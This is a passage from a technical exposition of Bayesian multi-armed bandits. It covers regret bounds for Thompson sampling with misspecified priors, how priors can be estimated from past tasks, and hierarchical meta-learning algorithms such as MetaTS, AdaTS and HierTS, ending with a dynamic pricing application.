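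The assumed prior is the same except that it gives the special action no chance of being the best. Thompson sampling with the correct prior tries the special action with probability about $\varepsilon$ per round, on the slim hope that it is the best. It usually is not, but the trial reveals the good action, which then pays almost 1 in every remaining round. With the wrong prior, Thompson sampling never tries the special action and keeps guessing among the ordinary ones. A trial in round $t$ is worth about $T-t$, so the difference adds up to about

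$$\varepsilon\sum_{t=1}^T(T-t)\approx\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}.$$

This is a quarter of the upper bound with $B=1$. With $k$ draws per round, the lower bound is $k$ times as large.

The construction needs many more actions than rounds, since otherwise the learner could find the good action by guessing. It also needs $\varepsilon$ to be much smaller than $1/(kT)$. These conditions explain why the result is consistent with the bound of order $\sqrt{KT}$ on Bayes regret under a correct prior. That bound is trivial when $K$ exceeds $T$, because $\sqrt{KT}$ then exceeds $T$.

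The problem is contrived, and Thompson sampling with the correct prior is a poor benchmark because it very rarely tries the special action and so earns almost nothing. A policy that accounts for the value of information would try that action in the first round under either prior and earn close to $T$. Thompson sampling loses $\varepsilon T^2/2$ by using the wrong prior instead of the correct one, but it loses far more by not seeking information.

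In a simpler example from the same paper, the loss is much smaller. Action 1 gives an average reward of 1/2 and action 2 always gives 0, but the assumed prior assigns probability $\varepsilon$ to action 2 always giving 1. The two copies of Thompson sampling choose different actions at some point with probability of about $T\varepsilon$, so that step of the proof is close to tight. But the first trial of action 2 gives 0 and rules out the false hypothesis, so both copies take action 1 in every later round. The mistake loses 1/2 in a single round, which makes the average loss about $T\varepsilon/2$. For ten rounds and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the average loss is 0.048, while the bound is 1. The loss grows quadratically only if a single different action changes the rewards for the rest of the task.

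### What a single reward cannot reveal

To use the bound, a decision-maker needs an estimate of the prior that is close to it in total variation. The estimate must come from the rewards in past tasks, and some features of the prior cannot be inferred from them if each task supplies only one reward.

Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, and an action's success probability has a Beta distribution. Beta$(\alpha,\beta)$ has mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ and becomes narrower as $\alpha+\beta$ grows. Beta(1,1) is uniform, while Beta(100,100) has 95% of its weight within about 0.07 of 1/2. If the decision-maker tries the action only once in each task, it succeeds with probability 1/2 under both priors, so even a million tasks would not distinguish them.

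A second trial in the same task does. The probability of two successes in a row is the average of the squared success probability,

$$\frac{\alpha(\alpha+1)}{(\alpha+\beta)(\alpha+\beta+1)},$$

which is $1/3$ for Beta(1,1) and about 0.251 for Beta(100,100). Under the uniform prior, a first success is real evidence that the action is good in this task, so a second success becomes more likely. Under the narrow prior it is mostly luck. With 300 tasks, the difference between the two frequencies is about three standard errors.

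The spread matters because it determines whether an action is worth exploring. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares two beliefs about a coin. Under the first, each toss independently lands heads with probability 2/3. Under the second, the coin either always lands heads, with probability 2/3, or always lands tails, with probability 1/3. Both give the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, but the probability of ten heads in a row is under 2% under the first belief and 67% under the second.

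*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) turns this into a bandit problem. All but one of $K$ actions are known to give a reward half the time, and the last gives one either always or never, with equal probability. The best plan is to try the last action once and keep choosing it if it gives a reward, for an expected regret of 0.25. Someone who knows only each action's probability of giving a reward on a single trial can't tell the actions apart, so they have to guess which one to test, and their regret is of order $K$.

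The decision-maker also can't learn about correlations between actions unless it tries two different actions in the same task. Suppose each of two advertisements sells to either 10% or 30% of customers, with equal probability. In one market the two always have the same rate, and in another they always have opposite rates. A shop that shows only one of the advertisements during each product launch sees the same distribution of sales in both markets, however many customers it has. But poor sales from one advertisement are a good reason to switch to the other only in the second market, because in the first both sell equally well.

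### How many tasks an estimate needs

For Beta priors, Simchowitz and colleagues divide $N$ tasks into $K$ equal blocks, one per action. In each task of a block, the decision-maker takes that block's action in at least the first two rounds. With exactly two, let $\hat m$ be the fraction of successes and $\hat q$ the fraction of tasks with two successes. Solving the formulas for the mean and for two successes gives

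$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\hat m(\hat m-\hat q)}{\hat q-\hat m^2},\qquad \hat\beta=\frac{(1-\hat m)(\hat m-\hat q)}{\hat q-\hat m^2}.$$

If $\hat m=1/2$ and $\hat q=1/3$, both estimates are 1, as they should be for the uniform prior.

The estimated prior is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

$$N\ge C\,\frac{K^2\log(K/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

One factor of $K$ arises because each action gets only $N/K$ tasks. The other arises because the squared errors for $K$ actions add up.

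The constant $C$ depends on the unknown prior and can be very large. The denominator $\hat q-\hat m^2$ estimates the variance of the success probability, which is 0.083 for Beta(1,1) and 0.0012 for Beta(100,100). With two trials per task, estimating this variance for one action with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 800 tasks under Beta(1,1) and about four million under Beta(100,100).

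Normal priors can also include correlations. Here the decision-maker takes two independently chosen random actions in the first two rounds of each task. The average reward from each action estimates its prior mean. For the covariance, one method repeats the same pair of actions $a$ and $b$ in two consecutive tasks. If the rewards are $r$ and $s$ in the first task and $r'$ and $s'$ in the second, then

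$$\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(r-r')(s-s')\big].$$

The unknown means cancel in the differences, and the noise averages out because it is independent from round to round. If the two random actions happen to be the same, the formula gives that action's prior variance. (With normal rewards and a known noise variance, single rewards would also reveal the variance of each action, but never the covariance of two.)

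The number of tasks required is now of order $K^4/\varepsilon^2$, because each pair of actions comes up in a fraction of the tasks of order $1/K^2$, and the squared errors add up over order $K^2$ covariances. If the covariances are known and only the means must be learned, order $K^2/\varepsilon^2$ tasks are enough. With six actions, learning the covariances too therefore multiplies the number of tasks by 36, ignoring constant factors.

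These counts combine with the $T^2$ bound. To keep the total loss over a later task below $\eta$, the decision-maker needs $2T^2\varepsilon B\le\eta$, or $\varepsilon\le\eta/(2T^2B)$. Substituting this into the requirement for Beta priors gives

$$N\ \text{of order}\ \frac{K^2}{\varepsilon^2}=\frac{4K^2T^4B^2}{\eta^2}.$$

With ten actions, ten rounds, $B=1$ and a permitted loss of one reward per task, this comes to four million tasks, not counting the constant and the logarithm. Doubling the length of the tasks multiplies that number by 16. The guarantee also does not cover what the decision-maker loses while exploring, and the estimate can be further off with probability $\delta$.

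Four million products would be enough, but few businesses launch that many. A decision-maker might manage with far fewer, because the figure comes from multiplying two worst cases. The bound places no restrictions on the prior or the rewards. Later work assumes linear rewards and normal priors, and uses that structure to get better rates. Because the proof of the $T^2$ bound needs little structure, it also extends to tasks with hidden states that change as the decision-maker acts.

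### If the family of priors is unknown

Two trials per task are enough for a Beta prior only because two numbers determine a Beta distribution. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) examines what is possible without assuming a family. It considers many coins with unknown probabilities of heads, each tossed $t$ times, so each coin is a task with one action. Two tosses per coin sometimes nearly determine the prior. For example, if the four outcomes of two tosses are equally common, almost every coin must be nearly fair, because any substantial variation among the coins would make matching tosses more common.

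Tossing each coin $t$ times reveals only the first $t$ moments of the prior, meaning the averages of $\theta,\theta^2,\dots,\theta^t$. Different priors can share these moments, and more coins do not help distinguish them. Tian and colleagues measure error by earth mover's distance, the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the worst case, the expected error of any estimate exceeds $1/(4t)$, however many coins there are.

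The psychologist F. M. Lord studied this problem in the 1960s for people who each answer a few test questions. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) recount this work in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*. They prove that maximum likelihood, which picks the prior that makes the observed data most probable, achieves the best possible order of error, $1/t$, when $t$ is at most of order $\log N$.

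*Minimax Rates for Learning Smooth Populations of Parameters* (Lee and Kennedy, 2026) shows that ruling out jagged priors does not solve the problem. When $t$ is below $\log N$, different smooth priors can produce exactly the same distribution of data. Even with a million tasks, this applies to up to 13 trials per task. The number of trials determines which features of the prior can be recovered, and the number of tasks determines how accurately. Assuming that the prior belongs to the Beta family avoids this problem, but if the assumption is false, $\varepsilon$ may never approach zero.

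A large $\varepsilon$ need not mean a large loss. Vinayak and colleagues give an example in which every coin is fair but the estimate gives each a 0.45 probability of heads. The total variation distance between the true and estimated distributions is 1, its maximum, but the earth mover's distance is only 0.05.

Features of the prior that $T$ trials cannot reveal should matter less in tasks of $T$ rounds. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, and two priors agree on all moments up to order $T$, including averages of products across actions. Under any given policy, every history of $T$ rounds then has the same probability under both priors, so the policy earns the same average reward under both. Someone who could compute the optimal policy would therefore lose no reward by using the wrong one of these priors. Thompson sampling still might, because its probability of choosing a given action depends on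 the whole posterior.

### Learning the correlations between six actions

Simchowitz and colleagues tested the value of a richer prior in simulations with six actions and ten rounds per task. The true prior was normal, with means of 0.5 for the first action, 0.1 for the fourth and 0 for the rest, and a variance of 1 for each. The actions formed two groups of three, with correlations of 0.9 within each group and none between groups. The noise variance was also 1.

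One experiment compared four versions of Thompson sampling over 10,000 tasks, with 100 repetitions. The first used the correct prior. The second kept a wrong prior throughout, in which all means were zero and nothing was correlated. The third learned the means but still assumed no correlations. The fourth learned both means and covariances by acting at random in an initial set of tasks, then kept its estimate fixed.

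Both learning versions soon overtook the one with the fixed wrong prior. The version that learned only the means levelled off well below the performance of the correct prior. The version that also learned the covariances took random actions for the first 5,000 tasks, then performed about as well as the correct prior over the remaining 5,000. That comparison leaves out the rewards it gave up while acting at random. The learning curves also somewhat overstate performance, because each point uses the exploration length that was best in hindsight.

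The correlations help because one reward gives information about a whole group of actions. If the first reward from an action is one unit above its prior mean, the correct prior raises the estimate for that action by 0.5 and the estimates for the other two in its group by 0.45. A prior without correlations leaves the other two estimates unchanged, so an agent using it has to explore six separate actions in ten rounds instead of two groups.

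The $T^2$ bound is too loose to predict the size of this effect. The second and third actions have average rewards within about 0.7 of each other in 89% of tasks under the true prior, but in 39% under the prior without correlations. The distance $\varepsilon$ between the two priors is therefore at least 0.5, which is ten times the largest value for which the bound could be informative in a ten-round task with bounded rewards.

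## Gaussian bandit tasks in sequence: putting a prior on the prior

Simchowitz and colleagues separate learning the prior from using it. A fully Bayesian decision-maker can do both at once by treating the prior as another unknown and giving it a hyperprior, a distribution over priors. *Meta-Thompson Sampling* (Kveton, Konobeev and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea in an algorithm called MetaTS and analyzes it for normally distributed rewards.

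The model has three levels. For action $k$ in task $n$,

$$m_{*,k}\sim\mathcal N(0,u),\qquad \theta_{n,k}\sim\mathcal N(m_{*,k},v),\qquad \text{reward}\sim\mathcal N(\theta_{n,k},\sigma^2).$$

The prior mean $m_{*,k}$ of each action $k$ is drawn once, before the first task. In each task $n$, the action's average reward $\theta_{n,k}$ is drawn around that mean, and each trial of the action returns $\theta_{n,k}$ plus noise. The decision-maker knows the three variances $u$, $v$ and $\sigma^2$ but never observes $m_*$ or any $\theta_n$. The actions have to correspond from task to task. In the shop, this would hold if the ten advertisements for every product followed the same ten templates. Then $m_{*,k}$ would describe how well template $k$ sells on average across products.

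The example throughout uses $u=0.25$, $v=0.01$ and $\sigma^2=1$, taken from the experiments of Kveton and colleagues. With these values, templates differ a lot (a standard deviation of 0.5), while products vary little around their template (a standard deviation of 0.1). Someone who knew $m_*$ would therefore know most of what matters about a new task before it began.

### Thompson sampling on two levels

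MetaTS handles each task as follows:

1. Draw one prior at random from the current distribution over priors (in the first task, from the hyperprior).
2. Run Thompson sampling with that prior for all $T$ rounds.
3. Use the record of the task to update the distribution over priors by Bayes' rule, then start the next task.

In the third step, the probability of the task's record under a candidate prior is an average over all the values $\theta_n$ could have had. The rule that chose the actions cancels out of the calculation, so the update depends only on the actions and their rewards.

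The simplest case has two candidate priors. In one experiment, rewards are 0 or 1, and the success probability of action 1 comes from either Beta(6,2), with mean 0.75, or Beta(2,6), with mean 0.25. The success probability of action 2 comes from the other distribution. If the two candidates start out equally likely and the first trial of action 1 succeeds, the odds become 3 to 1 in favour of Beta(6,2) for action 1. Eight successes in ten trials would make them about 20 to 1. Even infinitely many trials with a success rate of 0.8 would only bring them to 256 to 1, because a single task reveals at most one value of $\theta$, and Beta(2,6) occasionally produces a value near 0.8.

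### How much one task reveals about the prior

With normal distributions, the belief about each prior mean stays normal. Suppose it is $\mathcal N(\hat m,\hat u)$ before a task in which the decision-maker takes the action $c$ times and earns $\bar x$ on average. This average differs from $m_*$ for two reasons. The task's own $\theta$ differs from $m_*$, with variance $v$, and the noise in the rewards has not fully averaged out, which adds variance $\sigma^2/c$. The whole task therefore acts as a single observation of $m_*$ with variance $v+\sigma^2/c$, and the Gaussian update from the first section applies with that variance in place of $\sigma^2$:

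$$\frac1{\hat u_{\text{new}}}=\frac1{\hat u}+\frac{c}{cv+\sigma^2},\qquad \hat m_{\text{new}}=\hat u_{\text{new}}\Big(\frac{\hat m}{\hat u}+\frac{c}{cv+\sigma^2}\,\bar x\Big).$$

The fraction $c/(cv+\sigma^2)$ is the weight of the task. In the example, the hyperprior starts with a mean of 0 and a weight of $1/0.25=4$. If an action averages 0.5 in the first task, the belief about its prior mean changes as follows:

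| Trials of the action | Weight of the task | New estimate of the prior mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

The weight of a single task stays below $1/v=100$, however many trials it contains. A hundred trials in one task have a weight of 50, but spread over a hundred tasks they would have a total weight of 99. Trying an action briefly in many tasks is therefore a better way to learn the prior than trying it at length in a few.

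Thompson sampling gives most of its trials to the actions that seem best, so the estimates of their prior means soon become precise. If it never tries a bad-looking action during a task, that task adds nothing to the estimate of the action's prior mean. Under full feedback, every action would have a weight of $T/(Tv+\sigma^2)$ in every task.

The hyperprior partly makes up for this. Suppose action 1 had 100 trials in the first task, averaging 0.5, and action 2 had none. The belief about action 2's prior mean is still $\mathcal N(0,0.25)$. When MetaTS draws the prior means for the second task, action 2's has about a 19% chance of being higher, and in that case the algorithm begins by favouring action 2. An action whose prior mean is uncertain therefore has a fair chance of being tried eventually. An action with a low estimate and a narrow distribution is rarely tried, which is harmless as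 long as the estimate is about right.

### Why the first bound grows with the square of the task length

Kveton and colleagues prove that, with high probability and ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret of MetaTS over $N$ tasks is at most

$$\underbrace{N\sqrt K\Big(\sqrt{T+\tfrac{\sigma^2K}{v}}-\sqrt{\tfrac{\sigma^2K}{v}}\Big)}_{\text{solving the tasks with the prior known}}+\underbrace{K\sqrt N\,T^2}_{\text{learning the prior}}+KN+T.$$

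The first term, which grows in proportion to $N$, is the bound for Thompson sampling with the correct prior. The second grows only with $\sqrt N$, so its average per task shrinks towards zero.

As in the previous section, the $T^2$ comes from comparing two copies of Thompson sampling. Here, one copy uses the prior that MetaTS drew and the other uses the true prior. If the prior means differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the copies choose different actions in a given round with probability of order $K\varepsilon/\sqrt v$, so the extra regret in one task is of order $KT^2\varepsilon$.

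If every earlier task included at least one trial of every action, the error $\varepsilon$ in task $n$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$. These errors sum to about $2\sqrt N$ over $N$ tasks, which gives $K\sqrt N\,T^2$.

That condition may not hold, because Thompson sampling with a wrong prior may ignore an action for an entire task. Kveton and colleagues knew of no lower bound on how often it tries each action, so they analyze a modified MetaTS that takes every action once in the last $K$ rounds of each task, where the extra trials can't affect earlier choices. These trials account for part of the $KN$ term, and the regret they add per task never shrinks. The modification also makes the proof very conservative, because the proof uses a weight of 0.99 per task for an action whose actual weight may be 50.

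The guarantee is far too loose for tasks of ordinary length. With two actions and 20 tasks of 200 rounds each, the learning term $K\sqrt N\,T^2$ is about 358,000, while taking the worse action in all 4,000 rounds would lose about 2,300 on average. The learning term falls below the usual $N\sqrt{KT}$ only after about $KT^3$ tasks, or 16 million.

### Averaging over priors instead of drawing one

Basu and colleagues (2021), in *No Regrets for Learning the Prior in Bandits*, change one step of MetaTS. Their algorithm, AdaTS, keeps the same distribution over priors and updates it in the same way. But where MetaTS draws a single prior at the start of the task, AdaTS averages over all of them. For normal distributions the average is again normal, with a larger variance:

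$$\text{MetaTS: } \mathcal N(\tilde m,\,v)\ \text{ with }\ \tilde m\sim\mathcal N(\hat m,\hat u);\qquad\qquad \text{AdaTS: } \mathcal N(\hat m,\,v+\hat u).$$

The two algorithms choose their first action with the same probabilities, since drawing $\tilde m$ and then $\theta$ amounts to drawing $\theta$ from the wider distribution. They differ from the second round on. MetaTS keeps its $\tilde m$ for the whole task and treats it as certain, so in the example an action needs 100 trials before its data count as much as the drawn prior mean. AdaTS starts the first task with a variance of 0.26, so four trials are enough.

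A bad draw can therefore make MetaTS do badly for a whole task. Suppose one action is known to be worth 0, and the other has an average reward of 0.5 in the first task. In about one case in six, MetaTS draws a prior mean of $-0.5$ or lower for the second action. It then tries that action in the first round with probability at most one in 3.5 million, almost certainly doesn't try it in 200 rounds, and so loses 100 in expected reward. AdaTS tries the action with probability 1/2 in the first round. As tasks accumulate, $\hat u$ shrinks and the two algorithms become nearly the same.

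AdaTS also has a much better bound. Because it averages over the priors correctly, the parameters it draws have the same distribution as the true ones, given everything observed in all the tasks so far. MetaTS lacks this property within a task. With it, Basu and colleagues can drop the comparison between two copies of the algorithm, which produced the $T^2$, and use an information argument like the one Russo and Van Roy applied to a single task. In each round, the squared expected loss is at most a modest factor times the information gained. That information is partly about $m_*$ and partly about the current task's $\theta_n$ once $m_*$ is given. Adding up the rounds with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives, apart from that factor and the cost of some forced exploration,

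$$\text{Bayes regret}\lesssim\sqrt{NT\,I_{\text{prior}}}+N\sqrt{T\,I_{\text{task}}},$$

$$I_{\text{prior}}\le\frac K2\ln\Big(1+\frac{uN}{v+\sigma^2/T}\Big),\qquad I_{\text{task}}\le\frac K2\ln\Big(1+\frac{vT}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

There is only one $m_*$ to learn, so the information about it grows with the logarithm of the number of tasks $N$. With two actions and 200 rounds per task, 20 tasks contain at most 5.8 nats of information about the prior and 22 about the individual tasks. For 1,000 tasks, the limits are 9.7 and 1,099. Learning the prior thus adds regret of order $\sqrt{KNT}$, up to logarithms. For the 20 tasks, this is about 89, compared with 358,000 for MetaTS.

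Basu and colleagues prove the bound for rewards that are linear in $d$ parameters, where it becomes $\sqrt{dNT}$, with $K$ separate actions as a special case. They too had to force exploration, so the algorithm they analyze starts each task with $d$ actions that together cover every direction. This adds regret of order $dN$ in total.

### Experiments against learners that know or ignore the prior

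Kveton and colleagues compared MetaTS with two versions of Thompson sampling, one that knew the true prior and one that started every task from $\mathcal N(0,u+v)$. This distribution is correct for a single task, but starting every task from it ignores what earlier tasks show about the shared prior mean. Each of 100 runs drew a new prior from the hyperprior and consisted of 20 tasks of 200 rounds. The three problems were the pair of Beta priors, the normal example with two actions, and a linear problem with ten actions and two parameters.

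In all three, MetaTS's regret per task came close to the informed learner's within a few tasks, while the learner that ignored the shared prior did no better in the last task than in the first. A few tasks are enough because, under the Gaussian update, the standard deviation of an estimated prior mean falls to about 0.06 after five tasks of 100 trials each, which is less than the variation between tasks. With one trial per task, as the proof assumes, it would still be 0.33.

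The informed learner, which runs Thompson sampling with the correct prior, is not necessarily optimal, although Kveton and colleagues describe it that way. It can explore more than is worthwhile, as in the earlier one-round example, so another algorithm could do better.

Basu and colleagues repeated the normal experiment. AdaTS had about 30% less regret than MetaTS, and its regret was close to the informed learner's. When they raised the standard deviation of the hyperprior from 0.5 to 1, MetaTS's regret rose sharply, while AdaTS's stayed close to the informed learner's. In the linear problem with the wider hyperprior, AdaTS had less than a third of the regret of MetaTS. This fits the account of bad draws, since a wider hyperprior makes the early draws worse while $v$ stays at 0.01.

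The benefit of learning the prior depends on the ratio of $u$ to $v$. When Kveton and colleagues raised the standard deviation between tasks from 0.1 to 0.5, the same as that of the hyperprior, all the methods performed about equally well. Increasing the number of actions from two to eight did not reduce the benefit.

The gain from learning the shared prior also levels off in long tasks. At 200 rounds, the difference of square roots in the first term of the MetaTS bound is about 5.9 with $v=0.01$. For a learner that ignores the shared prior, $u+v=0.26$ replaces $v$ and the difference is 11.6. The gap is 5.8 at this length and can't exceed 11.4 however long the tasks are. This is consistent with *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*, where exploration adds a one-off amount of regret proportional to the standard deviation of the prior. A lower bound indicates that no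 algorithm can avoid this regret. For a learner that ignores the shared prior, it would be about five times as large ($\sqrt{0.26/0.01}$) at the start of every task.

### Tasks that run at the same time

MetaTS and AdaTS finish one task before they start the next. A shop may have several products on sale at once, and a recommender system that treats each user as a task has to serve users in whatever order they arrive. Hong, Kveton and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Bandits*, allow any set of up to $L$ tasks to be active in a round. Their algorithm is hierarchical Thompson sampling, or HierTS:

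1. Draw prior means from the current distribution over them.
2. For each active task, draw $\theta$ from the posterior that combines the drawn prior means with that task's own record.
3. Take the best action for the drawn $\theta$ in each active task.
4. Observe the rewards and update everything, including the distribution over prior means.

HierTS draws a prior as MetaTS does, but it draws a new prior every round, so a bad draw lasts for one round instead of a whole task. If the tasks run one after another, HierTS chooses actions with the same probabilities as AdaTS without forced exploration, because both draw from the correct posterior given all the data.

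The analysis splits the uncertainty about an action's average reward in two. Let $\tilde v$ be the variance that would remain if the prior mean were known, and $\hat u$ the current variance of the prior mean. Then

$$\text{Var}(\theta)=\tilde v+\Big(\frac{\tilde v}{v}\Big)^2\hat u,\qquad \tilde v=\Big(\frac1v+\frac c{\sigma^2}\Big)^{-1}.$$

After 100 trials in the first task of the example, $\tilde v$ is 0.005 and $\hat u$ is 0.0185, so the total is $0.005+0.0046$. Not knowing the prior mean accounts for almost half of the remaining uncertainty. That share falls as other tasks reduce $\hat u$ and as more trials in the same task reduce $\tilde v/v$.

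Hong and colleagues bound the two parts separately and show that, for tasks in sequence, not knowing the prior adds regret of at most order $d\sqrt{NT}$, with no forced exploration. This is about $d\sqrt{T/N}$ per task, which shrinks to zero as the number of tasks $N$ grows. In the earlier proofs, the forced trials added the same regret to every task, so the per-task bound did not shrink to zero.

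Running tasks in parallel adds some regret, because the decision-maker must act in all $L$ tasks before seeing any results. In the bound, the squared regret from learning has an extra factor that depends on $L$. With the example's variances and separate actions, this factor is 1.2 for one task at a time, 1.6 for five and never more than about 2.0. The proof for parallel tasks again needs forced exploration, in the first $d$ rounds of each task.

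Simulations with ten tasks of 200 rounds agree with this. HierTS had less regret than a learner that ignored the shared prior. It did about as well as a learner given the prior when the hyperprior's standard deviation was 0.5, but worse when the standard deviation was 1. Regret rose less than proportionally with the number of simultaneous tasks.

### Logarithmic bounds

The bounds so far all grow with $\sqrt T$ within a task, which is pessimistic for a fixed prior. *Finite-Time Logarithmic Bayes Regret Upper Bounds* (Atsidakou, Kveton and colleagues, 2023) proves that with a known normal prior, Bayes regret can grow as slowly as $\log^2T$, which matches a lower bound that Lai found in 1987 for very long tasks. This is consistent with Bubeck and Liu's lower bound of order $\sqrt{KT}$, because the priors that make a task that hard change with its length, concentrating on cases in which the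 best action leads by only about $\sqrt{K/T}$.

Guan and Xiong (2024), in *Improved Bayes Regret Bounds for Multi-Task Hierarchical Bayesian Bandit Algorithms*, carry this over to many tasks with an unknown prior mean. For a finite set of actions they replace random draws with an optimistic rule, called HierBayesUCB. It takes the action with the highest sum of posterior mean and a multiple of the posterior standard deviation. They also sharpen the HierTS bound by a factor of $\sqrt{\log(NT)}$. The next table follows Guan and Xiong's own comparison for tasks in sequence, without constants and logarithms:

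| Algorithm and analysis | Solving $N$ tasks | Learning the prior |
|---|---|---|
| MetaTS, Kveton and colleagues | $N\sqrt{KT}$ | $K\sqrt N\,T^2$ |
| AdaTS, Basu and colleagues | $N\sqrt{dT}$ | $\sqrt{dNT}$ |
| HierTS, Hong and colleagues | $dN\sqrt T$ | $d\sqrt{NT}$ |
| HierBayesUCB, Guan and Xiong | $dN$ | $d$ |

The HierTS bound has a larger power of $d$ than the AdaTS bound because it allows infinitely many actions. The bound in the last row depends on $T$ only through the logarithms that the table omits, and learning the prior adds almost no regret, however many tasks there are. But the constants in this bound depend on the gaps between the best action and the others, and they become very large when another action is nearly as good as the best.

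It isn't clear how much the regret bound can be improved, because Hong and colleagues give no matching lower bound. They point out that lower bounds on Bayes regret are rare.

### Does the hyperprior only move the problem up a level?

All of these algorithms take the hyperprior as given. Someone who doesn't know the right prior presumably doesn't know the right distribution over priors either, so adding a hyperprior may not help.

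Kveton and colleagues ran MetaTS with a hyperprior whose standard deviation was three times too large or three times too small, and Basu and colleagues did the same with AdaTS. Neither algorithm failed badly. Regret changed somewhat for MetaTS, sometimes for the better, and hardly at all for AdaTS.

The error from a wrong hyperprior fades because the decision-maker uses the hyperprior only once, while evidence about $m_*$ accumulates over all the tasks. A wrong prior that is never revised causes errors in every task. In the example, a hyperprior that is three times too narrow has a weight of 36 instead of 4, while a single task with 100 trials has a weight of 50. If an action keeps averaging 0.5, the estimate of its prior mean after one such task is 0.29 under the narrow hyperprior and 0.46 under the correct one. After five tasks, the estimates are 0.44 and 0.49.

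These errors were mild, however, because both sets of experiments changed only the width and left the hyperprior centred in the right place. A hyperprior that is confidently wrong brings back the trap from the first section, where the decision-maker compares an uncertain action with one worth 0.5. Under the fixed prior $\mathcal N(0,0.01)$, they try the uncertain action about once in 3,500 tasks of 1,000 rounds. If they keep $v=0.01$ but put a hyperprior $\mathcal N(0,0.01)$ on the prior mean, AdaTS draws from a distribution with variance 0.02 and tries the action about once in five tasks. With a hyperprior variance of 0.0001, the chance is back to about one in three million per round, so the extra level helps only if the decision-maker allows for enough uncertainty there.

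Theoretical guarantees for such cases are weak. The proofs for AdaTS and HierTS require the true prior to be a draw from the assumed hyperprior. For a wrong hyperprior, one can treat all $N$ tasks as a single problem of $NT$ rounds and apply the bound of Simchowitz and colleagues, which covers general Bayesian decision problems. If the hyperprior is off by $\varepsilon$ in total variation, the loss is at most $2(NT)^2\varepsilon B$. For 20 tasks of 200 rounds, this is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below 1/8,000. The bound also grows with the number of tasks, because it does not account for how the error fades.

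Adding further levels is possible but weakens the regret guarantee. *Deep Hierarchy in Bandits* (2022) analyzes trees of unknown quantities with any number of levels, although its trees link actions within one task. Its regret bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the height of the tree.

The objection applies more strongly to the variances than to the hyperprior. The standard versions of MetaTS, AdaTS and HierTS learn only the prior mean, and Guan and Xiong's analysis also assumes that $u$, $v$ and $\sigma^2$ are known. Suppose average rewards vary between tasks with variance 1, but the decision-maker assumes $v=0.01$. Even after learning $m_*$ perfectly, they start each task from $\mathcal N(m_*,0.01)$ when the true distribution is $\mathcal N(m_*,1)$. This prior is too narrow, as before, and the update cannot widen it. The loss therefore grows in proportion to $N$, just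 as it would without a hyperprior.

In an experiment with images, Basu and colleagues gave AdaTS ten tasks in which it had to pick images of one class, such as a particular handwritten digit. An image from that class gave a reward with probability 0.9 and any other with probability 0.1, so AdaTS's assumption of normal rewards was false. The hyperprior was a standard normal, not fitted to the data. By the second task, the average of the images that AdaTS chose in the first round already resembled the rewarded class, even with handwritten characters from many alphabets and only ten rounds per task. The covariance of the prior, however, came from a separate set of training images.

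A decision-maker can learn the prior's spread by starting with a finite list of candidate priors with different variances, as in the example with two Beta priors. MetaTS and AdaTS have versions for such lists, but these can only choose among the priors on the list. Basu and colleagues prove no regret bound for the AdaTS version. For normal priors, they saw no obvious way to extend AdaTS efficiently to an unknown covariance. *Empirical Bayesian Multi-Bandit Learning* (Jiang and Zhu, 2025) instead estimates the covariance from the data and uses the estimate as if it were known.

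## Product pricing and linear rewards: estimating the prior by deliberate exploration

MetaTS and AdaTS learn the mean of a normal prior but take its variances as given. A seller who keeps launching new products usually knows neither. Bastani, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Meta Dynamic Pricing*, estimate both from the sales of earlier products and then run Thompson sampling with the estimated prior, a form of empirical Bayes. Unlike a hyperprior, a point estimate doesn't represent the remaining uncertainty about the prior, so the seller has to explore deliberately to make the estimate accurate and allow separately for the error that remains.

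### One pricing experiment per product

The seller offers $N$ products one after another, each for $T$ rounds. In every round the seller sees a list $x$ of $d$ features, such as the time of year or facts about the customer, and sets a price $p$ within a fixed range. Demand for product $n$ is then

$$D=\alpha_n^\top x+p\,\beta_n^\top x+\text{noise},$$

with normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The coefficients $\alpha_n$ set the level of demand, and $\beta_n$ its reaction to price. Together they form the parameter vector $\theta_n$, which has $2d$ entries and comes from the same prior $\mathcal N(m_*,\Sigma_*)$ for every product. Under Thompson sampling, the seller draws $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the posterior and charges the price that would maximize revenue, $p\times D$, if the draw were correct.

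Bastani and colleagues give the example of Rue La La, an online retailer that sells limited sets of new items in events of one to four days and changes prices at most a few times a day. The retailer therefore faces a great many tasks with only a few rounds each.

The seller sees demand only at the price charged. Suppose there are no features, so that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are single numbers. If $\alpha=1.2$ and $\beta=-0.3$, the best price is 2, which sells 0.6 units per round for a revenue of 1.2. If $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=-0.1$, a price of 2 also sells 0.6 units, but the best price is 4, with a revenue of 1.6. If the second pair is true, a seller who believes the first and keeps charging 2 loses 0.4 per round, even though the sales match that belief. A price of 2 is uninformative here, like the second action in the problem with two hypotheses.

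The covariance $\Sigma_*$ matters because it captures the correlation between the level of demand and its slope. Customers often accept higher prices for products in high demand. If the prior includes this correlation, strong sales at one price are evidence about how customers would react to another price. A seller whose prior leaves it out has to learn the level and the slope separately for each product.

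### Exploring within a product and across products

For each product, the seller first alternates between the lowest and highest permitted prices to avoid getting stuck at an uninformative price. Using these extremes is the fastest way to estimate the slope $\beta$. With a noise variance of 1, one round at a price of 1 and one at a price of 5 give an estimate of $\beta$ with variance $1/8$, whereas prices of 1.9 and 2.1 give a variance of 50.

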